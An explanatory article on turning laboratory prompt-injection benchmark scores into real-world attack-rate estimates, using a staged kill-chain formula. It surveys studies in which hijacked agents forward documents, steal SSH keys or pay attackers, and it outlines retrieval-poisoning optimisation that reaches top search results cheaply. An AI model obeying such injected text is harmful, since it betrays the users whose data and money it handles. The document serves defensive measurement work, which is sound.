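# Estimating real-world attack rates on AI agents from laboratory benchmarks that skip stages of the attack

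## The stages of an attack and the rate to be estimated

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as email, a browser or a command shell, to carry out a task for someone. Agents read a lot of material written by strangers, who can use it to try to steer them. Security researchers measure how well this works by giving an agent hostile text many times and counting how often it follows the instructions in the text. The share of trials counted as successes is the attack success rate (ASR).

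An ASR of 20% means that the model obeyed the attacker's text in one test in five when the text had already reached it, not that one real attack in five would succeed. A real attacker must first get the text to the agent and past any filters. After the model obeys, the surrounding software must still allow the action, and the action must still do the damage. Estimating a real-world rate therefore requires estimating how often each of these missing steps succeeds.

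### An email assistant reads a hostile message

Suppose an assistant can search, summarise and send mail from its owner's account, and the owner asks for a summary of the night's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains a passage asking the assistant to forward some documents to an outside address. The model receives the owner's request and the stranger's message as parts of one text. If it treats the passage as an instruction, it calls its send tool and forwards the documents. The owner still gets a summary and may not notice anything wrong.

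Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that an AI system reads. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls it "agent hijacking" when the target is an agent. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes the weakness to agents combining trusted instructions and outside data in a single input. The user is the attacker in direct prompt injection but the victim in the indirect kind, where a single poisoned page or document can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it.

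The email case occurs in practice. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, list EchoLeak as a vendor-confirmed flaw that let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. These cases show that the attack is possible and that people attempt it, but not how often it works.

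### The kill chain

The practice of dividing an attack into stages comes from the military. US targeting doctrine describes a "kill chain" of six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), who worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They were concerned with well-funded groups that attacked repeatedly, sometimes for years. Their chain has seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (building the hostile file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives, which usually means stealing data.

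An intrusion succeeds only if every phase works, so defenders can stop it by blocking any one of them. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and, while analysing the attempt, discovered a previously unknown exploit. In March the group got past the delivery defences with a new method, but the attempt failed because it reused the exploit. Someone measuring only the delivery defences in March would have wrongly counted that attempt as a successful intrusion.

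*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adapts the kill-chain model to applications built on language models. It uses "promptware" to mean malware that takes the form of a prompt. The first stage, initial access, ends when the hostile text enters the language model's context, which is the text the model is working from. Next is privilege escalation, or jailbreaking, in which the hostile text gets the model to do something its training or instructions would have it refuse. In reconnaissance, the text gets the model to look over the files and tools within reach. In persistence, the text is saved in a memory or a stored document so that it outlasts the session. Command and control gives the attacker a channel for sending new instructions, and lateral movement spreads the attack to other agents, users or applications. The last stage, actions on objective, is the harm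 itself.

Real attacks skip many of these stages. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge this, and their survey of 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 supports it. Three attacks went through two stages, eleven went through three, thirteen through four and nine through five, but none went through six or seven. One of the five-stage cases is Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated against email assistants in March 2024. It arrived by email, jailbroke the model, stayed in the mail database, copied itself into outgoing messages and leaked data. An attack on ChatGPT Search later that year needed two stages, hidden text on a web page and a distorted answer. An attacker doesn't need to jailbreak a model to get it to do something it would do anyway.

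The promptware chain describes attacks well, but multiplying the probabilities of all seven stages would give far too low an estimate of the attack rate, because most attacks need only three to five. Two of the stages, persistence and lateral movement, increase the scale of a successful attack rather than being obstacles to it, and one injection that spreads can compromise many systems.

### Six stages and one formula

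For an estimate, the useful stages are the ones that every attack has to pass. In the email example there are six:

1. Launch: the attacker sends the message.
2. Delivery: the message reaches a mailbox that the assistant reads, and the assistant fetches it.
3. Filtering: spam filters and injection detectors let it through.
4. Model compliance: the model, with the message in its context, follows the hidden instruction.
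5. Permission: the access rules allow the forwarding, as does the owner if the assistant asks first.
6. Completed harm: the documents arrive, and they are documents the attacker wanted.

Exposure occurs when attacker-written content enters the model's context, after filtering and before compliance. (The "initial access" of Brodt and colleagues therefore covers the first three stages.) This order is a simplification, because a mail gateway filters messages before they reach any mailbox, and some products check the model's planned actions after it has complied. An analyst can move a stage as long as its probability is still calculated only over the attacks that reach it.

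Launch supplies a count and the other five stages supply probabilities:

expected successes per year = N × d × f × c × p × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, d is the probability that an attempt reaches the agent, and f is the probability that it then gets past the filters. The compliance rate, c, is the probability that the model follows the instruction, given exposure. p is the probability that the action goes through, given that the model complied, and h is the probability that harm follows, given that the action went through. The end-to-end rate is the product of the five probabilities. An event tree, covered in a later section, diagrams the same calculation and also shows the outcomes in which the attack fails.

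Suppose attackers send 1,000 hostile emails. Of these, 600 reach assistants, 150 of the 600 get past the filters, the model complies with 30 of the 150, the permission rules allow 12 of those 30 actions, and 6 end in harm. The compliance rate counts only the emails that got past the filters, so it is 30 out of 150, or 20%. Using 30 out of the 1,000 sent, or 3%, in the formula would count the earlier losses twice. The product of the rates is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.006, or six in a thousand.

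Suppose a laboratory without a filter had shown the model all 600 delivered emails, and the model had obeyed 60 of them. The compliance rate of 10% would be correctly measured, but the formula would then predict 3 harms instead of the actual 6, because the 150 emails that got past the filter were harder to resist than the average of the 600. The formula holds even when the stages are not independent, provided each rate is measured on the attacks that survived the previous stage. Laboratories often cannot measure that.

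Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied a real chain of this kind, in which an attacker plants a false memory about the user. The assistant has to store the memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and then act on it. They measured the three stages separately, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored so few planted memories (15, in the set of goals that involved using tools) that following only those would have given very noisy estimates of the later rates. On later tasks remote from the attacker's goal, GPT-5.5 stored 88% of the memories, retrieved 19.3% of those and acted on 11.8% of what it retrieved, which multiplies to an end-to-end rate of 2%. With a retrieval method that returned the planted memory every time, the rate would have been 10.4%. On tasks close to the attacker's goal, the end-to-end rate reached as much as 66%. The success rate of this attack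 could therefore be reported as 88%, 66% or 2%, depending on whether it referred to storage alone, the whole chain on close tasks or the whole chain on remote ones.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw agent, isolates a stage more directly. Some of its attacks first had to alter the agent's stored files, which did not always work. For these attacks, the researchers inserted the altered content themselves, so the first phase always succeeded, and then counted how often the agent carried out the harmful action. This is a sound measure of the second phase's success rate, but the end-to-end rate is that figure multiplied by the first phase's success rate.

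### Rates that readers confuse

Much of the confusion about attack rates is about which denominator to use. The 1,000 emails above yield at least five different rates. The table assumes that the emails went to 500 assistants over one year.

| Rate | Divides by | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Per exposure | Times that hostile text entered the model's context | Model obeys in 20% of cases; harm follows in 4% |
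| Per attempt | Attacks launched | 0.6% |
| Per campaign | Attackers, each with a whole series of attempts | About 26% for an attacker who sends 50 emails |
| Per agent-year | Agents in use for one year | 0.012 harms |
| Per population-year | Years, for all 500 agents together | 6 harms |

The campaign figure is the probability of at least one success, 1 − 0.994⁵⁰, and it holds only if the 50 emails succeed or fail independently. The expected totals in the last two rows don't depend on independence.

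Benchmark scores nearly always belong in the first row. In the formal definition that Damianakis and Psounis adopt, the attacker's text is already in the model's context, and the probability covers only what the model does next. In each of CAISI's test scenarios, the agent encounters the attack while doing a legitimate task. For one test of its browser agent, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explicitly defines the ASR as a percentage of the attacks that each model encountered.

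Laboratories usually count an "attempt" from the point where the hostile text is already in place, so their rate per attempt is, in the table's terms, a rate per exposure. Repeating the attack moves that figure towards a campaign rate. When CAISI ran five kinds of attack once each, the average success rate was 57%; over 25 tries at each, it rose to 80%. With far more repetition, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants made more than 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against all 13 models they targeted. That finding matters to anyone who faces a determined attacker, but it is nearly useless for estimating the odds that a single malicious email will succeed.

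Even when a benchmark score has a clear denominator, we can infer very little from it about a year's losses. The three deployments below use the same model, with the same 20% compliance rate. All figures are invented.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack reaches the agent | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| Attack passes the filters | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| Model complies | 20% | 20% | 20% |
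| Action goes through | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| Harm follows | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected successes per year | 6 | 3,600 | 0.05 |

Deployment C can expect one success in twenty years, and deployment B about ten a day. If B switched to a model that complied only 2% of the time, it would still expect 360 successes a year, sixty times as many as A has with the weaker model. The score is still useful within a single deployment, where halving the compliance rate halves the expected number of successes if everything else stays fixed, but it cannot rank deployments that differ in the other rows.

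### Two opposite errors

The more common error is to read a benchmark ASR as a real-world rate, which can alarm or reassure readers. A VentureBeat headline gave a 31% hijacking rate for Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards engaged, which sounds as if it happened to customers. The figure came from a test in which professional red-teamers attacked the agent in 129 web environments. The article is more careful and stresses how much the rates differ between surfaces. In a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded against the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

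The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the next model and bases its headline on a success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios. That is a real improvement. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that browser agents meet, which they are not, zero successes in 129 trials would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. At that rate, the expected number of completed harms in Deployment B, which has 45,000 exposures a year, would still be about 400 a year.

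The opposite error is to conclude that a system is safe because nobody has reported an attack on it in the field. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger on organisations that "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Rehberger argues that the error reinforces itself, because organisations treat each month without an incident as a reason to drop another human check.

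A year without harm is weak evidence that a firm's defences are strong. By the formula, a firm with deployment A's end-to-end rate of 0.6% that received 100 hostile emails in a year would have a 55% chance of suffering no harm. If attackers sent it 10,000 the next year, the same firm should expect 60 successes. This also assumes that the firm would notice a successful attack, but the owner of the email assistant saw only a summary.

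## What a benchmark success rate measures

Researchers choose what counts as a trial and a success, and their choices can change the same agent's ASR by tens of percentage points. To use a score in the formula from the last section, an analyst has to know at which stage of the attack chain the trials began and which stage an attack had to reach to count as a success.

### Trials that begin after delivery

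Two benchmarks from 2024 became models for later ones. The simpler one, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), has 17 requests that a user might make, such as asking for reviews of a dentist, and 62 instructions that an attacker might plant in the material the agent fetches. Pairing every request with every instruction gives 1,054 test cases.

In each case the researchers assume that the agent has already called the right tool and received a response containing the planted instruction, and they test what it does next. If the attacker wants immediate harm, such as a bank transfer, the attack succeeds when the agent's next action is to call the harmful tool. Stealing data takes two steps, fetching the data and sending it out, and GPT-4 generates the tool's reply to the first. An agent built on GPT-4 took the first step in 32.7% of the data-theft cases and the second in 97.7% of the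 cases that got that far, so 31.9% of the thefts succeeded. The success rate across both kinds of attack was 23.6%.

Zhan and colleagues made two further choices that affect the success rate. Many models of the time produced output that the software could not parse. The main rate excludes these trials, because unreadable output shows neither obedience nor resistance, and a second rate includes them. If 60% of an agent's outputs are valid and 20% of the valid ones are successful attacks, the main rate is 20% and the second is 12%. The main rate is a better measure of the model's resistance, and the second is closer to what an attacker would have achieved against that agent. The researchers also corrected about 30% of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 drafted, adding a missing detail that the tool needed, such as the currency of a trade. Real attackers make such mistakes too, and those attacks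 fail.

The second benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is more realistic. Agents work through whole tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency or bank, and choose their own tools. *AgentDojo* combines 97 user tasks with a set of attacker goals to make 629 security cases. Its targeted ASR is the share of these cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A program checks this by inspecting the simulated environment after the run, for instance to see whether money has moved.

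An agent that chooses its own tools might never open the poisoned item. To prevent this, each task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to solve it, and the attack is placed in the output of those calls, so an agent that does the task properly will read it. Both benchmarks set the chances that an attack is delivered and that it gets past filters to 100%, so they estimate something close to *c*, the compliance rate. Most other benchmarks do the same. One exception is the LLMail-Inject contest, which a later section covers along with filters.

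The estimate is only "close to" *c* because it also depends on the agent's skill. In the results of Debenedetti and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 69% of the tasks when nobody attacked it and had an ASR of 47.7%. Command R+, a weaker model, solved 25% and had an ASR of about 1%. Weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it, so the lower ASR doesn't make Command R+ safer in any useful sense. One way to check for this is to give the agent the attacker's task as if the user had asked for it, and see whether it can do it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this check as part of AgentDojo. The same paper counts more than 900 pairs of tasks and attacks in the benchmark, compared with 629 in the original, so two AgentDojo scores may have different denominators.

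### An audit of one benchmark

Building exposure into the trials works only if the software actually plants the attacks. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited an unnamed benchmark and found that its software planted an attack only when a text field in the test file matched one of four fixed strings. For any other value, it planted nothing and gave no warning. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent, but the software still counted all 43 as trials.

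Taken alone, a fault like this makes a model look safer than it is. If a model obeys all four attacks that reach it, its compliance rate is 100%, but its score is 4 out of 43, or 9%. The audited benchmark had a second fault with the opposite effect. It counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the agent did with that tool. If a user asked for a database lookup and the attacker wanted a different query on the same database, the benchmark would count the attack as successful even if the agent ran only the user's lookup.

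Shaw measured the second fault by scoring the same 258 recorded runs in both ways. Scoring by the name of the tool gave an ASR of 21.7% (56 successes). Scoring by the arguments, meaning what the agent told the tool to do, gave 1.2% (3 successes). The runs pool two models, with and without defences, and all three real successes came from one model, GPT-5.6-terra. The 1.2% is therefore not the attack rate of any particular system, but the comparison still holds because both figures come from the same runs.

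The largest correction was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The audited benchmark had given it an ASR of 62.8%, but on Shaw's rebuilt version it followed none of the 43 attacks, even though it read the planted text in 41 of them. This comparison is weaker than the previous one because the attacks changed along with the scoring. The old software had mostly repeated one crude attack, while the new version delivered 43 subtler ones. Zero out of 43 is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 8%. Shaw concludes only that the reported vulnerability did not appear in a valid test.

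Nobody knows how common these faults are, because Shaw audited only one benchmark and left a wider survey to future work. AgentDojo should avoid the scoring fault because it checks the end state. InjecAgent scores by tool, but the attacker's tool is by design different from the one the user's request needs. The audit is therefore a poor reason to discount every published score. It is a good reason to ask for logs of individual runs, because the audited benchmark had saved only percentages, and readers could not have found either fault from those.

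### Diverted agents and completed attacks

Even with accurate logs, researchers have to decide how far an agent must go before an attack counts as a success. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and the forum Reddit. The attacker could post comments and issues like any other user but could not alter the page or other people's posts. Each agent faced 84 tests, built from 21 attacker goals such as deleting a project or changing the email address on an account. *WASP* scored every run at two points. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task. A program then checked the final state of the site to determine whether the agent had completed the attacker's goal.

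The attacks diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases. According to the paper's summary, agents completed the attacker's full goal in at most 16% of cases, but the highest figure in its results is 14 out of 84, or about 17%. The last column below assumes that every completed attack began with a diversion.

| Agent | Diverted | Full goal completed | Share of diverted runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
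| o1, tool instructions in the system message | 86% | 17% | 19% |
| o1, tool instructions in the developer message | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to rank instructions by source | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, warned about injections in its prompt | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The two scores can rank attacks in opposite orders. Evtimov and colleagues delivered each attack in two forms, with the attacker's goal either inside a link or in plain text. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the link version diverted the agent in 81% of cases but never completed the goal. The plain-text version diverted it in 26% of cases and completed the goal in 7%. They explain that this agent worked from screenshots, so it followed the link but may not have been able to read all of the instruction hidden in it.

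The study calls the wider pattern "security through incompetence". Diverted agents clicked on the wrong things, lost track of what they were doing or drifted back to the user's request. The completion figures are a poor guide to current systems because the agents in the study date from early 2025 or before, and agents have become far better at long tasks since then. An analyst who treated 16% as a ceiling would be relying on a weakness that developers are working hard to remove. The diversion figures are also out of date, but it is harder to guess whether current rates are higher or lower, because developers have also trained newer models to resist injections.

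WASP calls the completed-goal score "ASR end-to-end", but its trials start with the agent on a page that already contains the attack. The score is therefore a rate per exposure and leaves out delivery and filtering.

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) divides the chain more finely, into four checkpoints. Wang put a unique token in each attack and logged every place it appeared. The attack is "exposed" when the token appears in something the agent reads, "persisted" when the agent writes it to memory, "relayed" when a second agent reads it from there, and "executed" when it appears in an outgoing action. The study has 950 runs on five models: 428 attacks on undefended agents, 80 on defended ones, 256 clean controls and 186 pilot runs, mainly with PDF documents.

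Exposure was 100%. Wang reports this as a finding, but it follows from the design, since the tasks told the agents to read the same records and pages that held the attacks. (The paper gives the figure for "764 attacked runs", a total that includes the 256 controls.) The results for undefended agents, leaving out the pilot, were:

| Model | Attacked runs | ASR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
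| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 53% | 41–65% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 68 | 25% | 16–37% |
| GPT-5-mini | 136 | 3% | 1–7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 0% | 0–5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 0% | 0–4% |

The token helps show where an attack stopped. In one scenario, a first agent summarises a web page into a shared memory and a second agent works from the summary. The token reached the memory in 8 out of 8 runs each with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, in 3 out of 20 with GPT-5-mini, and in 0 out of 40 with the two Claude models. The first Claude agent had left the token out of its summary, so the second never received it. An ordinary score for the second agent would also be 0%, which a reader could mistake for proof that it resists attacks. The method can miss an attack, however, if a summary drops the token but keeps the instruction in other words.

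The measured success rate also depends on how many of the agent's steps the benchmark scores. Wang found that GPT-4o-mini usually carried out the attack one step after reading it, while some DeepSeek runs finished the whole legitimate task first and acted up to 12 steps later. A benchmark that scores only the model's next action, as InjecAgent does for immediate harm, would record those late runs as failed attacks.

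Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, treat late and partial attacks as separate categories. They generated 12,536 artificial agent runs and labelled every step. The labels distinguish agents that serve the attacker to the end, agents that take one or two harmful steps and then return to their assigned task, agents that act after a delay, and agents that read the attack and refuse. They trained a simple detector on surface features, and it caught 88% of full takeovers but only 23% of delayed attacks and 8% of partial ones. Because the runs are artificial, they can't show how often each pattern occurs in practice, but the detector's results suggest that a crude success test will miss some kinds of attack far more often than others.

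### One model on several surfaces

DeepSeek's 25% in Wang's table (17 of 68 runs) pools results from four attack surfaces, none of which had a rate close to 25%. DeepSeek obeyed the attack in 0 of 24 runs when it sat in a stored memory record (95% interval 0–14%), and in 8 of 8 when it arrived in the live result of a tool call (68–100%). It also obeyed in 8 of 8 runs of the shared-memory scenario, and in 1 of 28 where the attack was an instruction to raise its own access rights.

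The average depends on how many runs Wang happened to give each scenario. If all four had had the same number, the same behaviour would have produced an ASR of 51%. In general:

benchmark ASR = w₁ × ASR₁ + w₂ × ASR₂ + …

Each ASR on the right is the rate for one surface or scenario, and each *w* is that surface or scenario's share of the trials. A benchmark's designers choose the weights for their own reasons, often just by combining every task with every attack. To estimate a real-world rate, an analyst should weight each surface by its share of the exposures the deployment actually faces. This requires the separate rates, and the average is of very little use.

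Both of the extreme DeepSeek results come from small samples. Their intervals are far enough apart that luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but they describe repeats of the same few scenarios. Wang also ran the models at temperature zero, the setting that makes their output most repeatable, so 24 runs provide less information than 24 different attacks would. The scenarios differ in their tasks as well as their surfaces, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the surface.

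*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) answers that question with a more controlled experiment. Across 13 models and AgentDojo's four environments, the experimenters placed the same attack text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. They kept the task, the agent software and the success test the same.

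Gemini 3 Flash followed 8.8% of the attacks in tool outputs and 74.6% of those in tool descriptions. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, following 54.9% of the attacks in tool outputs and 6.8% of those in tool descriptions. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks in tool outputs but followed an average of 29% of those in tool descriptions. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (45%) ranked in opposite orders on the two surfaces. The 95% interval for that share is 40% to 53%, which includes the 50% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Knowing which of two models was safer on one surface therefore did little to predict which was safer on the other.

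The conventional test, which covers only tool outputs, can understate a model's risk, but its effect on model rankings is more concerning than the size of the understatement. Sakib and colleagues calculated how far each model's attack success rate on tool outputs fell below the rate on its worse surface. The mean gap was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the total. These two models had the lowest rates of all 13 on tool outputs, so testers could not have identified them as exceptions from those results alone.

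If a model was weaker on one surface in three of the environments, it was weaker on the same surface in the fourth in 77% of cases (interval 60–92%). An analyst can therefore use surface results from another task for the same model, with some caution. Using results from a related model is riskier, because the pattern did not hold for unseen model families. The study also covers only two surfaces and mainly one style of attack.

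### What a live machine adds

Nearly all of these tests use simulated tools, but *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) ran the agent OpenClaw on a real server with working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, a live browser and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Its 169 attack cases had goals such as switching off the firewall, forwarding a summary of the inbox or sending cryptocurrency to the attacker. An attack counted as a success only if the planted text had influenced the agent and the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged each run, and the researchers checked concrete effects against outgoing mail, transaction records and system settings.

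Across five models, the total attack success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals leave out a lot, as the rates for three of the models show.

| Surface | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% | 6% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 34% | 50% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
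| Public web tutorials | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 27.2% | 27.8% |

The group-chat row is the best argument for testing on live channels. Every model failed every case, even when the attacker was a stranger without permission to message the agent directly. Zhao and colleagues inspected the software and found that OpenClaw passed group members' messages to the model in the role reserved for its user, while it labelled web pages and emails as tool results. So the models were at least partly responding as they should to an instruction from their user. A simulation that gave the model the same text as a tool result would have missed this problem, much of which a developer could fix without changing the model.

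Of the 18 successful attacks against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat. For someone who runs the same agent without group chats, the relevant attack success rate is 3 out of the remaining 154 cases, or about 2%.

LivePI still assumes exposure. The researchers asked the agent to inspect the poisoned file or follow the poisoned link, so the score doesn't estimate how often an agent would come across one on its own. The study reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals. With only four repository cases, even a perfect 4 out of 4 is compatible with a true rate of about 50%. The judge was also from the same family as one of the models under test.

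### What a score must state

An analyst can use a score in an estimate only if its source states the attack surface, the exposure condition, the success test, the type of attacker and the number of attempts. Without the exposure condition, the analyst cannot tell whether the trials already include attacks that were never delivered or were filtered out. The success test determines which later terms in the formula the score already includes.

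| Success test | Example | Already in the score | Still to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent turns to the attacker's goal | Evtimov and colleagues, diversion | Compliance | Delivery, filtering, permission, harm |
| Agent calls the attacker's tool | Zhan and colleagues | Compliance | Delivery, filtering, permission, harm |
| Test environment ends up as the attacker wanted | Debenedetti and colleagues; Evtimov and colleagues, full goal | Compliance and the agent's skill at finishing | Delivery, filtering, permission checks, real-world harm |
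| Real effect on a live machine | Zhao and colleagues | Compliance, permission and much of the harm, for one configuration | Delivery, filtering |

WASP's 17% rate for completed goals already excludes attacks that failed because the agent carried them out badly, so an analyst who lowers it to account for those failures counts them twice. Using the 86% rate for diversions without lowering it ignores those failures altogether.

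A benchmark success rate depends on the type of attacker, and many benchmarks give the attacker knowledge that a stranger would lack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that an attack succeeded 47.7% of the time when it addressed GPT-4o and its user by their correct names, but 23.2% of the time when it got the user's name wrong. In WASP, attacks that referred to the user's current task diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50% of cases, even with a warning in its prompt, compared with 32% for generic attacks. Someone who sends the same message to thousands of strangers would have a success rate closer to the lower figures. An attacker who studies one company and its defences may exceed even the higher figures, as a later section discusses.

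Some scores combine several attacks into one trial, which can make the number of attempts hard to spot. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count a case as a success if any attack from a collection works on it. If five attacks each succeed 20% of the time, independently, that method gives a success rate of 67%. This figure is reasonable for an attacker who can try all five, but it overstates the compliance rate for a single email by more than a factor of three.

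LivePI's email result for Claude Opus 4.6 can be stated with all five conditions. In OpenClaw, with the hostile email already retrieved from the inbox, an attacker using fixed templates and one attempt per case achieved the intended goal in 1 of 50 cases. The 95% interval is about 0.4% to 10.5%. An analyst with a similar installation could substitute that range for *c*, *p* and most of *h* in the formula, and would then need figures for how many hostile emails arrive in the inbox, get past the filters and reach the model.

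## Whether malicious content reaches the agent

An analyst can count the attacks that reach an agent from either end. From the attacker's end, the count is the number of items that attackers plant, multiplied by the chance that an agent fetches each one. From the agent's end, it is the number of items that the agent fetches, multiplied by the share that carry an attack. Both methods count the same events:

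N × d = R × q

The earlier formula multiplies N, the attempts per year, by d, the delivery probability. An analyst who knows R, the number of items the agents fetch in a year, and q, the share of those items that are hostile, can use R × q in place of N × d, and should not multiply R × q by d.

Either method can work for email, since a company can log the hostile messages that arrive. Nobody can count every hostile page on the web, so for a browsing agent it is usually more practical to start from what the agent reads. For email, d is a probability, because one email normally goes to one mailbox. For the web, d is the average number of fetches per planted page, which can be far greater than 1 because thousands of agents may fetch the same page.

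### How a search chooses what the agent reads

Some agents read everything that arrives. The email assistant in the first section summarised all the night's messages, so the attacker only had to get a message into the inbox. An agent that answers questions from a large store of documents reads only the few that a search returns. For this kind of agent, d includes the chance that the search returns the attacker's document.

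Many of these searches rank documents by how close they are in meaning to the user's query. An embedding model turns the query and each document into long lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system treats each list as a direction in space and scores each document by the cosine of the angle between its direction and the query's, which is 1 when the directions are identical. It then passes the highest-scoring documents to the language model.

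If the system passes on five documents, a malicious one has to outscore all but four of the genuine ones. This is hard for ordinary attack text, because an instruction to forward files has little in common with a question about travel expenses. Chang, Bao and colleagues tested this in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, using 11 standard collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each. They chose 100 queries from each collection and planted one malicious document for each query. Ordinary malicious text never reached the top five in any collection.

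They then optimised the text to score highly for its target query, which cost as little as $0.21 per query. The optimised text reached the top five almost every time on most of the collections, and usually more than 80% of the time on harder ones.

The attack failed more often when genuine documents closely matched the question, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million short passages, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity score of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. A company with many documents that closely match a question is therefore somewhat better protected on that question than a company with few.

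### What delivery costs the attacker

These retrieval rates assume that a user asks the question the attacker prepared for. If one user in ten asks it during the year, and the search returns the attacker's text 95% of the time, d is 9.5% for each user. The attacker doesn't need to predict the exact wording, because when Chang and colleagues rephrased the queries, retrieval fell by less than 10 percentage points on most collections. Preparing for several phrasings at once removed that loss. At 21 cents a query, an attacker could prepare for 100 different questions for $21.

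Not knowing which embedding model the target uses is harder to get around. On a collection of financial questions, text optimised for OpenAI's embedding model reached that model's top five results for 90% of queries. Text optimised for any of seven other models reached the top five on OpenAI's model for between 0% and 30% of queries. Text optimised for OpenAI's model transferred better, reaching the top five 74% of the time on average across all the models tested.

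Chang and colleagues did not test searches that combine similarity with keyword matching, or that use a second model to re-rank the results. An analyst whose agent uses such a search has no measured value of d and should work with a wide range. (The LLMail-Inject contest had a retrieval rate of 97.6%, but its setup favoured delivery.)

The delivery probability d depends partly on how hard the attacker tries. For the same agent and the same documents, it can be close to 0 for someone who plants ordinary text and close to 1 for someone who spends a few dollars and guesses the embedding model correctly. An estimate of d based on careless attacks will therefore be too low for a more careful attacker. It is safer to estimate d separately for the two kinds of attacker than to average them.

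Some real attackers already work on delivery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported that Zscaler, a security company, found two campaigns whose operators had manipulated search engines to rank their sites higher. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested its own agent on the site with 26 language models, and four of them made the payment. The tests sent the agent straight to the site, so they measure compliance but not how often the search manipulation would bring an agent there.

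### Text that wins a search may also change compliance

Chang and colleagues also followed the attack through to the harm. They used emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company whose staff mail is a public research collection, and wrote ten questions that one employee might plausibly ask an assistant. For each question they planted a single malicious email. In a system where several agents based on GPT-4o divided up the work, the best version of the attack got them to steal the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers, in 80% of trials. (The paper's abstract says "over 80%".)

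When GPT-4o worked as a single agent, the same kind of theft succeeded in only 2% to 4% of trials. The search returned the malicious email every time in both this system and the larger one, so the whole difference arose at later stages. Chang and colleagues suggest that in the larger system, the agent that ran the code trusted a request from another agent and never saw the email behind it.

The study also included the usual laboratory test, which puts the attack text straight into the model's context. Text placed this way succeeded in 58% of trials on the multi-agent GPT-4o system, compared with 80% for text that had to be retrieved by a search. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the order was reversed, at 54% for placed text and 36% for retrieved text. The placed-text results had standard deviations of 18 and 23 percentage points between repeats, so neither gap is firm evidence on its own.

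Still, the two tests used different text, and the formula's compliance rate, *c*, has to be measured on text that can reach the agent. An analyst who used the 58% as *c* and assumed perfect delivery would predict a 58% success rate for an attack that succeeded 80% of the time.

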